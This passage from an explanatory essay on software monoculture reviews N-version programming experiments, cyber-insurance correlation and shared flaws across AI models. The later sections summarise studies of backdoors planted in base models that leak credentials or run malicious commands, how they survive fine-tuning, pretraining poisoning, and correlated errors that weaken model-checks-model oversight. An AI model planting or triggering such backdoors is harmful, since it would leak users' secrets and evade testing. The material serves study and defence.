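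The model assumes that infected machines contact others at random. Inside a company, a worm may reach only neighbouring computers, and the arrangement of systems then matters as much as their number. In a row of ten computers, five of each kind, a worm that attacks one kind cannot spread if the two kinds alternate, but it can infect all five if they sit together. Temizkan, Park and Saydam (2017) looked for the best arrangement on a network while allowing for flaws that different products share. Researchers can use scans to estimate v after a flaw becomes public and honeypots to measure how fast a worm searches, but they cannot measure c for a worm that does not exist yet.

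### Why owners might not switch

Even when variety would make everybody safer, each owner may prefer that someone else switch programs. Neti and colleagues described this as a game between two computer owners who use the same program. Sharing its flaws costs each of them c₂, and switching to the alternative costs c_w. If switching costs less than sharing, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to switch.

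Suppose sharing costs each owner $10 and switching costs $4. If they agree that one will switch, their total cost is $4. If they decide separately, each may stay with a probability of

(c₂ + c_w) / 2c₂ = 14 / 20 = 70 percent

At that probability, neither can do better by choosing differently. They both stay 49 percent of the time and both switch 9 percent of the time, so they end up with the same program 58 percent of the time. Their average total cost is $14, more than three times what it would be with an agreement.

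Neti and colleagues concluded that offering people a choice of software is not enough, and that some coordination would help. This supports Geer's call for government action, at least if the model's assumptions hold. In the model, all computers are equally valuable and all flaws are equally easy to find. Applying the model also requires knowing how the risk grows with the number of users, and how far the convenience of common software offsets that growth. Neti and colleagues had no data on this and proposed collecting some in hacking competitions by letting teams choose which of two services to run.

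### Insuring against a shared flaw

Insurers have to account for correlation when they set prices. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, a 2022 survey, separates risks that strike a single company from "systematic" risks, which come from a common vulnerability, and "systemic" risks, which spread by contagion. The variance formula describes systematic risks, and the worm model describes systemic ones.

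*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation between failures within one company from correlation between failures at different companies. An insider who sabotages a company's network can cause many failures there but few elsewhere. A company that has 100 computers and loses one computer a year, at $10,000 each, can pay for repairs out of its income. If all 100 fail together once in a century, the average loss is the same, but the company faces a bill for $1 million and has good reason to buy insurance. The insurer can cover that risk cheaply only if its other customers don't have similar losses in the same year. Insurance should therefore work best where correlation is high within companies and low between them. A flaw in software that most companies use is hard to insure against because it makes both correlations high.

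One of their models, the beta-binomial, has two steps. It first draws a failure probability for the whole year at random, from a family of curves called beta distributions, and then lets each company fail independently with that probability. Bad years are bad for everyone, which creates the correlation. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, and wants enough money for 199 years out of 200. If keeping spare capital costs 10 percent a year, and the insurer has no other expenses, the premiums work out as follows:

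| | Independent failures | Beta-binomial model with r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 100 | 100 |
| Claims it must be able to pay | about 127 | about 525 |
| Spare capital above average claims | $27 million | $425 million |
| Premium per customer | $10,270 | $14,250 |

The correlation raises the premium by nearly 40 percent without changing the average loss. Some companies would refuse to pay that much. In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), Böhme and Kataria studied when a market can exist under both kinds of correlation.

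Böhme and Kataria estimated correlation from data rather than anecdotes, using attacks on honeynets, which are networks of decoy computers. They gave only rough ranges. Decoys record the number of attempted attacks, but insurers need to know how often customers lose money, which can be very different when defences are good.

According to Böhme, Laube and Riek, insurers received few cyber claims in the 1990s and took this as a sign that risk was building up. Fear of a "cyber hurricane" led reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to stop covering such risks in the early 2000s. A market developed later, with estimated premiums of $2 billion to $3.25 billion a year around 2015, but most policies covered only part of the costs and set tight limits. *Cyberinsurance pricing models* (2025), a review in the British Actuarial Journal, calls the level of empirical support for the models "egregiously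 low".

An insurer can find out which components its customers share by asking them for software bills of materials and scanning their public servers. It would then know how many customers a flaw in OpenSSL, for example, could affect at once. It would not know how likely such a flaw is, but it could limit how many policies it sells to companies that depend on the same component.

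## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail independently

The argument for running several versions of a program is strongest if their flaws are independent. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs fail together far more often than independence predicts. Running several versions still makes failures rarer, but the gain varies so much between experiments that nobody can count on a particular figure.

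Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Several teams receive the same specification, and each writes the program without talking to the others. The system runs every version on every input, and a voter selects the answer most versions give. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, that happens on about three inputs in a million.

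Some proponents expected such large gains from using multiple versions that they thought each version would need less testing, and one suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two early systems that compared two programs instead of using voting. This design is dangerous only if both programs make the same mistake at once. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

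### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program in Pascal. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each student got 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

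The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and it failed on an input if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed.

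Even programs that fail independently will sometimes fail on the same input by chance. Suppose program A fails on 10 of 1,000 inputs and program B on 20. If the failures are independent, B should fail on 2 percent of A's ten bad inputs, which is its overall rate, so the expected number of joint failures is 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.2. One joint failure would not be very surprising, but eight would be.

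Version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 25 failed 97 times, so if their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 2,297 × 97 / 1,000,000 = 0.22. They failed together 94 times, although their programmers studied on opposite coasts. Other pairs came close to independence. Versions 6 and 22, for example, shared 15 failures, compared with an expected 11. For all 27 programs together, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independence would give an expected 127 inputs on which more than one program failed, about a tenth of the number observed.

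### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Some came from the same misunderstanding. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

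Programs can also fail together without containing the same fault, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory in 1985. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence predicts that two versions fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

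Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another cause of joint failures. If a result is true whenever condition A or condition B is true, a mistake about A affects the result only when B is false. When two programs receive the same inputs, their mistakes about A can therefore cause failures only on the same subset of those inputs. If B is false on one input in 100, even independent mistakes about A will cause joint failures 100 times as often as multiplying the programs' observed failure rates would predict. The launch problem has many such "or" rules, so Bishop considers it something of a worst case. But programs with few such rules, written for later experiments, also failed together more often than independence would predict.

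### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the 1986 result. They said the students in that experiment had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages and hardly any faults were identical.

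In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. They also thought the study's programs had little chance to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms. Their own programs had failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment. They acknowledged that the inputs in that earlier experiment might have been unusually difficult.

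Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics had worked on the project, and its data also contradicted independence. Knight and Leveson were clearly right that separately written programs don't fail independently. The critics had a point about the development process, since a later flight-control project with a stricter procedure and more testing ended with 11 of 12 programs free of known faults.

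### What voting gained

Joint failures reduce the benefit of voting without eliminating it. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that the average program in the 1986 experiment failed on 698 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have failed on about one input in a million.

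The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions are a better buy than one excellent version, and that their advantage grows as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues checked this against the NASA programs, which had run under six simulated conditions. The gain from voting ranged from 2 to 64 times, and it was smallest under the condition where the individual programs were most reliable. Hatton may be right about some software, but a buyer can't tell in advance whether a particular product will behave like the 1986 programs or the NASA ones.

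Results also varied widely between groups of three programs, so a company that builds only one group could do much better or worse than the average. According to Bishop, 60 to 80 percent of the groups in the NASA experiment outvoted every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20 percent or less.

### The same experiment with AI agents

Cost used to be the other objection to N-version programming, and AI has largely removed that objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which are AI products that write, run and correct programs by themselves. The agents used 23 models in total, and each model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

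| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |

The AI programs were more reliable individually, but voting made them only three times better. Their failures also look closer to independent than they were, because one bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and so raised the number of joint failures expected under independence. Among the 17 Rust programs, which did not include that program, Ron and colleagues observed 419 joint failures, while independence predicts about 5.

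The main cause was a single mistake in geometry. To find out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the AI programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

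The published totals imply that 18 of the 21 programs that ever failed shared the same 419 failures. A random group of three programs has a 31 percent chance of including at least two of these 18, in which case its majority vote fails on all 419 inputs. Almost none of the other groups ever failed. Models from different companies made this mistake, and in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they call it the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The one bad program caused more than half of all individual failures, and without it the average program would have failed 173 times, not much more than the average group's 131. Voting mostly protected against a program that failed on one input in a hundred, which a few hundred more tests would probably have caught. The experiment also covers only one problem, which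 has been public since 1986, so solutions to it may have been in the models' training data.

### More problems and more models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions in five languages to 224 programming contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On their scale, where 1 is perfect, reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for three programs voting and 0.91 for five.

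Voting achieved about 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was 27 percent with three programs and 24 percent with five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and asking for an unconventional solution hardly helped. The choice of models mattered most. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69 percent with five programs.

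Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and the best mixed pair scored 0.97. A developer who can identify the best model should therefore use it before paying to run several models together. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available at the time. The stronger models in their sample had fewer failures in common with other models but still repeated their own failures.

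Programs that fail on different inputs can also share a cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it.

Neither AI experiment looked for security flaws, but an analysis cited in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) did. It found that at least 62 percent of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models were vulnerable, and that all the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem concludes that two companies with separate staff and budgets may still not be independent if both use the same model, for instance when one company writes the code and the other checks it.

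### Flaws that operating systems share

Records of real vulnerabilities are more encouraging. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues wanted to know whether running different operating systems would help intrusion-tolerant services, which run on several machines and keep giving correct answers while an attacker controls a few of them. If three machines vote and all have the same flaw, one exploit gives the attacker a majority. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, they examined about 15 years of entries for 11 operating systems in NIST's vulnerability database and found that several combinations of systems had few vulnerabilities in common.

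These records partly contradict the laboratory results, but the two kinds of study measure different things. In the laboratory, every program received the same million inputs, so researchers could calculate how many joint failures to expect by chance. They can't do this for operating systems because nobody knows how many flaws each system could have had, so even a few shared flaws might be more than chance would produce. The database also misses some similarities, because if programmers of two systems make the same mistake in separate code and researchers discover the flaws separately, each flaw normally gets its own entry.

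The programs differ too. The launch program is a few hundred lines long and has a few places where programmers commonly make mistakes. Unrelated operating systems have millions of lines and different designs. An exploit usually depends on details of the code, so an attacker may need a second exploit for the second system even if its programmers made the same kind of mistake. Systems that share code offer much less protection. Ubuntu's users, for example, inherited Debian's weak keys.

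Different products can also help detect attacks. Han, Gao and Deng, in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, describe systems that give the same input to several products and treat a difference in their behaviour as a sign of intrusion. This works as long as one attack doesn't take over all the products in the same way.

### Random variation between copies

Artificial diversity is much cheaper than writing a second program because a computer produces the variants. Address randomisation, which Windows Vista used, places a program at random in memory. This doesn't disturb the program, because the operating system gives it the correct addresses when it starts. If an attacker guesses an address wrong, the processor jumps to data or to the middle of unrelated code. It usually executes a few meaningless instructions and then does something forbidden, so the operating system stops the program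 and the attempted break-in causes only a crash.

Other methods change the program's machine code. *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, by Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, describes one designed to counter code-reuse attacks, in which the attacker strings together fragments of the program's own code. These attacks rely on every target having identical fragments.

Randomisation protects less well the more guesses an attacker gets. If there are 65,536 possible positions and a server restarts after every crash with its memory arranged as before, an attacker who makes 100 guesses per second will succeed after five and a half minutes on average. With 4.3 billion positions, it would take about eight months, and somebody would probably notice the crashes. An attacker who can read the memory doesn't need to guess, so a leak like Heartbleed could supply the addresses for a different attack.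 Birman and Schneider reported in 2008 that researchers had already broken several kinds of artificial diversity, and warned that the record a program leaves after a crash might reveal its secret arrangement.

The random changes don't alter what a program calculates, so shuffled copies of Debian's key generator would all have drawn their keys from the same small set, and shuffled copies of Infineon's library would have built their primes with the same formula. The changes wouldn't have prevented Log4Shell either, because Log4j was working as designed when it fetched the attacker's code.

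A separately written library would probably have escaped the Debian and Infineon flaws, but not a weakness in the algorithm itself. Ordinary testing tends to miss faults that come from the specification. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor-protection programs in which only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing did.

### How much independence to count on

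Using three versions reduced accidental failures by an average factor of about 3 with AI agents, 4 in the NASA project, 13 in the stricter flight-control project and 19 in the 1986 experiment. A designer can hope to reduce failures by a factor of a few, but should never multiply the versions' failure rates together, because that assumes they fail independently. US regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

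None of these figures applies directly to attacks. If one exploit works on two of three versions, an attacker can use it every time, even if ordinary users would rarely trigger the flaw. The operating-system records suggest that few exploits work on more than one unrelated product. Little can be inferred from them about AI-written products, which may have more in common than they appear to.

Diversity also works best when the versions are good. Bishop pessimistically assumes that any two faulty versions fail together. If each version has a 50 percent chance of being free of faults, a group of three is no safer than one program. If the chance is 90 percent, using three versions instead of one cuts the risk from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

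A second version of a program may be more useful before release than afterwards. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, without knowing the right answers in advance. In one project that Bishop reviews, this method found 31 of 33 faults, though in two others it found only about half and two thirds. It would have exposed the circle mistake easily, unless both versions contained it and so agreed every time. A correct program and one with that fault disagree on about one input in 2,400, so 200 tests have only an 8 percent chance of revealing it, but 10,000 tests have a chance of more than 98 percent.

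## Experiments on whether AI models inherit or share flaws

The AI agents that made the same mistake about circles used models from several companies. AI systems can share a flaw because their makers call the same hosted model, adapt the same base model, or train separate models on similar data with similar methods. A flaw in a hosted model reaches every customer at once. Adapting a base model weakens an inherited flaw but often doesn't remove it. Separately trained models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance, although researchers disagree about how much of this happens because some questions are hard for any model.

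### One model behind many companies

Two companies that use the same hosted model may give it different instructions, but it will tend to make the same mistakes for both.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated how correlated errors could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated company then interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If every company uses the same model to fill the same kind of job, the same quarter of applicants get all the interviews and 75 percent get none. If 20 companies chose independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get none. When 20 companies used a mixture of models in the simulation, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections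 were errors.

Most of the improvement came from the companies not all using the same model. When they used different models from one developer, or each developer's latest model, they shut out only slightly more people than when they used a random mixture.

### What a base model passes on

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Pretraining is very expensive, so many companies adapt a base model that someone else has trained.

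A base model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three coding models that made them leak secret credentials. The researchers then adapted the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples of ordinary programming work and then using reinforcement learning. Before adaptation, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs that contained the trigger. The table shows how many it worked on after adaptation, and the same count for a second backdoor that the researchers had strengthened to survive adaptation. Model sizes are in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

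| Size of the model | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. Differences of one or two inputs could easily be chance. The backdoor never went off on 100 matching inputs without the trigger, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would not have noticed it.

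*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast between simple backdoors and one designed to survive fine-tuning. After further training on a different kind of task, the persistence of the simple backdoors fell below 30 percent, often to zero, while the durable one stayed at 99 to 100 percent.

Base models also pass on quirks that nobody planted. People often prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate, although the two are the same, and language models show similar biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines which stage of training such biases come from. The researchers trained every combination of two base models and two sets of fine-tuning examples three times each, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases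 than models with the same fine-tuning examples. The main experiment fine-tuned only a small add-on to each model, which might have left more of the base intact than usual, but the researchers got the same result with fully fine-tuned versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

An earlier study had less clear-cut results. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with a common component fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10 percent of people and their failures are independent, both should fail the same 1 percent, so an actual figure of 3 percent gives a score of 3.

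They first looked at training data, using loan records from Germany and census records from the United States, among others. Models trained on the same records generally had higher scores than models trained on different records from the same source, with some exceptions. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, systems that shared a base model failed on the same people less often than systems without one, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. The systems had to recognize whether a person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were built on a base model called CLIP, and the others learned only from the celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that the systems without CLIP had learned the peculiarities of that one collection, while CLIP had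 seen a far wider range of images. Leaving a base model unchanged and adding a simple classifier on top produced more shared failures than fine-tuning all of it, both for photographs and for text.

So avoiding a common base model does not help much if everybody trains on the same small dataset instead. The systems in this study were much smaller and more specialized than today's language models, so its general warning is more useful than its ranking of methods.

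Attackers can also poison the text used to pretrain a base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch on web text to which they had added 0.1 percent poisoned documents. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the agent ran the malicious command at least once.

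| Size of the model | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string in other text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On general ability tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent and a clean one scored 58.3 percent, so the tests did not reveal the backdoor. A share of 0.1 percent is still a lot of text, about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But the largest model still had some of the backdoor when the researchers cut the share to one part in 200,000. Commercial models are far larger, and nobody has shown that the increase with size continues that far. If it does, developers who have never shared a model could still end up with the same backdoor, because they all train on text from the public web.

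### Wrong answers in common

Kim and colleagues also compared how over 350 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The real pairs agreed 60 percent of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had more answers per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected by chance.

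Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic design. Some pairs with different brands were almost identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for variety would have got practically none. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

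More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, after adjusting for the higher agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

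Newer tests in other subjects also found that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gives no way to identify which one.

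*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Earlier research usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

Choosing the best model for each question cannot help with questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent. As with the two populations of computers in the section on theory, the correlation between pairs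 was not enough to predict how often all of them fail at once. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent. A few of the problems may also have a mistaken official answer, which would make every model appear to fail.

These results matter for companies that use one model to check another, since the checker is useful only if it disagrees when the first model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, both accept a false claim with probability

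p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 percent. Reducing both error rates to 15 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8 percent.

The two correlations are averages, one for models from the same family and one for models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them using one of two methods for reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. Choosing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that method, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with the other. For a company choosing a checker, accuracy therefore matters more than who made the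 model.

The same researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. The method can't detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

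### Similar models or hard questions

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for models in general, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and not because the models learned the same mistakes. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty to see how much of the agreement between models these explained. They explained most of the apparent similarity, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the estimates predicted.

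This seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, who had checked for difficulty in their own data and found that it made only a slight difference. But Jo and colleagues also showed that their correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI models, which probably have much in common, the models seemed unrelated. This happened because the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. The similarity among the OpenAI models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

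They confirmed this with 40 models that they had built by the same method, a kind of decision-tree program, to predict people's incomes from census data. These models also seemed unrelated when analysed alone. Jo and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the leaderboard models are independent or all too similar for the method to work.

When a company uses one model to check another, an error that both make gets through whatever its cause, but the cause affects what the company should do next. If the models share a blind spot, a model trained on different data might help. If the question is hard for any model, the company needs a better model or a person who knows the subject.

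### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can do harm without an attack or a serious flaw. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that companies may hire worse people overall if they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm.

Suppose two companies each want to hire one of three candidates. To either company, A is worth 10, B is worth 1 and C is worth nothing. Recruiters usually rank them correctly as A, B, C, but 20 percent of the time they underrate A and rank them B, C, A. The two companies' recruiters make this mistake independently. A commercial algorithm makes it only 10 percent of the time, but gives the same ranking to every customer. The companies hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

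If both companies rely on their recruiters, A stays unemployed only when both recruiters make the mistake, which happens 4 percent of the time. If only one does, the other company hires A. If both companies use the algorithm, A stays unemployed 10 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a company hires.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
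| Company uses its recruiters | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Company uses the algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Each company is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and end up with 5.00 instead of 5.30.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers many kinds of ranking errors, as long as two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second on the same list. Second, the company that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both companies would choose even though both would be better off if they both used recruiters. The theorem doesn't show that most algorithms have this effect. In the example, an algorithm that made the mistake less than 4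 percent of the time would be better for everybody.

Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against much of the criticism. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people are left without one. If three candidates compete for two jobs and all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate misses out under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a one-third chance in both cases. Kim and colleagues got a different result for interviews because the companies in their study did not go further down the list when other companies wanted the same people.

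Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm gives people too little control over their prospects or is too easy to game, and find that these arguments can count for or against sharing one. They take the theorem's point about information more seriously, since separate evaluators notice different things. But companies could use all that information by combining many algorithms into one and sharing it, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

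Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which each company had one job to fill. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the companies used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The companies hired the best people when each used a different developer's latest model, and did worse when they all shared one. But the simulation picked the shared model at random, so it doesn't show that companies would do worse by sharing the best one.

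The defence of shared algorithms in hiring doesn't apply well to security. That defence depends on the number of jobs being fixed, but the number of computers an attacker can take over isn't. A combined algorithm that every company uses would also give an attacker a single target, even if it is harder to fool than the algorithms it combines.

In November 2026, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several models that rarely all fail the same person. They proved that the answer depends on why a model fails. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and the dataset has 1,000 people. The chance that it includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and if it includes nobody, ten models trained on it can all fail the group, however the developer varies the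 training. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes a dataset of about 4,600 people.

If the failure comes from the random choices made during training, repeating the training helps. Suppose the dataset is good enough, but a fifth of training runs produce a model that fails a particular person. Three independent runs will all fail that person only 0.8 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for training methods that usually produce the same model from different samples of data when the random choices are the same. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no decisions rather than language models, but they suggest that a company claiming to offer diverse models should be able to say whether the models differ in their data or only in their random choices.

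### How a model flaw differs from a code flaw

A flaw in code usually behaves the same way in every copy, as Heartbleed did on every vulnerable server, whereas a flaw in a model appears with a probability that depends on the wording of the input and how the developer adapted the model.

A backdoor that rarely works may still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has a 20 percent chance of working, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Even at 7 percent per attempt, the chance is 52 percent. Hu and colleagues counted successes over 32 attempts for this reason. If all their prompts were equally vulnerable, their figure of 92.7 percent would correspond to about 8 percent per attempt. If some prompts never set off the backdoor, repeating them doesn't help the attacker.

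The average also doesn't show how many products are at risk. Suppose 1,000 companies adapt a base model with a backdoor, and attacks on their products succeed 20 percent of the time. Every product might fail one time in five, so a patient attacker could eventually break them all. Or 200 products might always fail while the other 800 are safe. Each figure from Zhan and colleagues describes a single adapted model, so their experiment can't distinguish between these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to adapt the same base model in many different ways and attack every version.

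In this respect, adaptation resembles artificial diversity. But a failed attack on a randomised program usually crashes it, while a failed attempt to trigger a backdoor may just produce an ordinary answer.

Model flaws are also harder to find and repair. An administrator can check a server's OpenSSL version against a list of vulnerable versions, but can't tell whether a base model's flaw survived adaptation just by knowing that a product uses that model. Ordinary tests won't find a backdoor if the testers don't know its trigger. A patch for a library replaces the faulty code, whereas more fine-tuning on the same ordinary examples reduced but did not eliminate the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues had planted in a model. The surest remedy is to start again from a clean base model. Every company that adapted the old one has to do this for itself, just as every maker of a program with a statically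 linked library has to rebuild it with the patched version.

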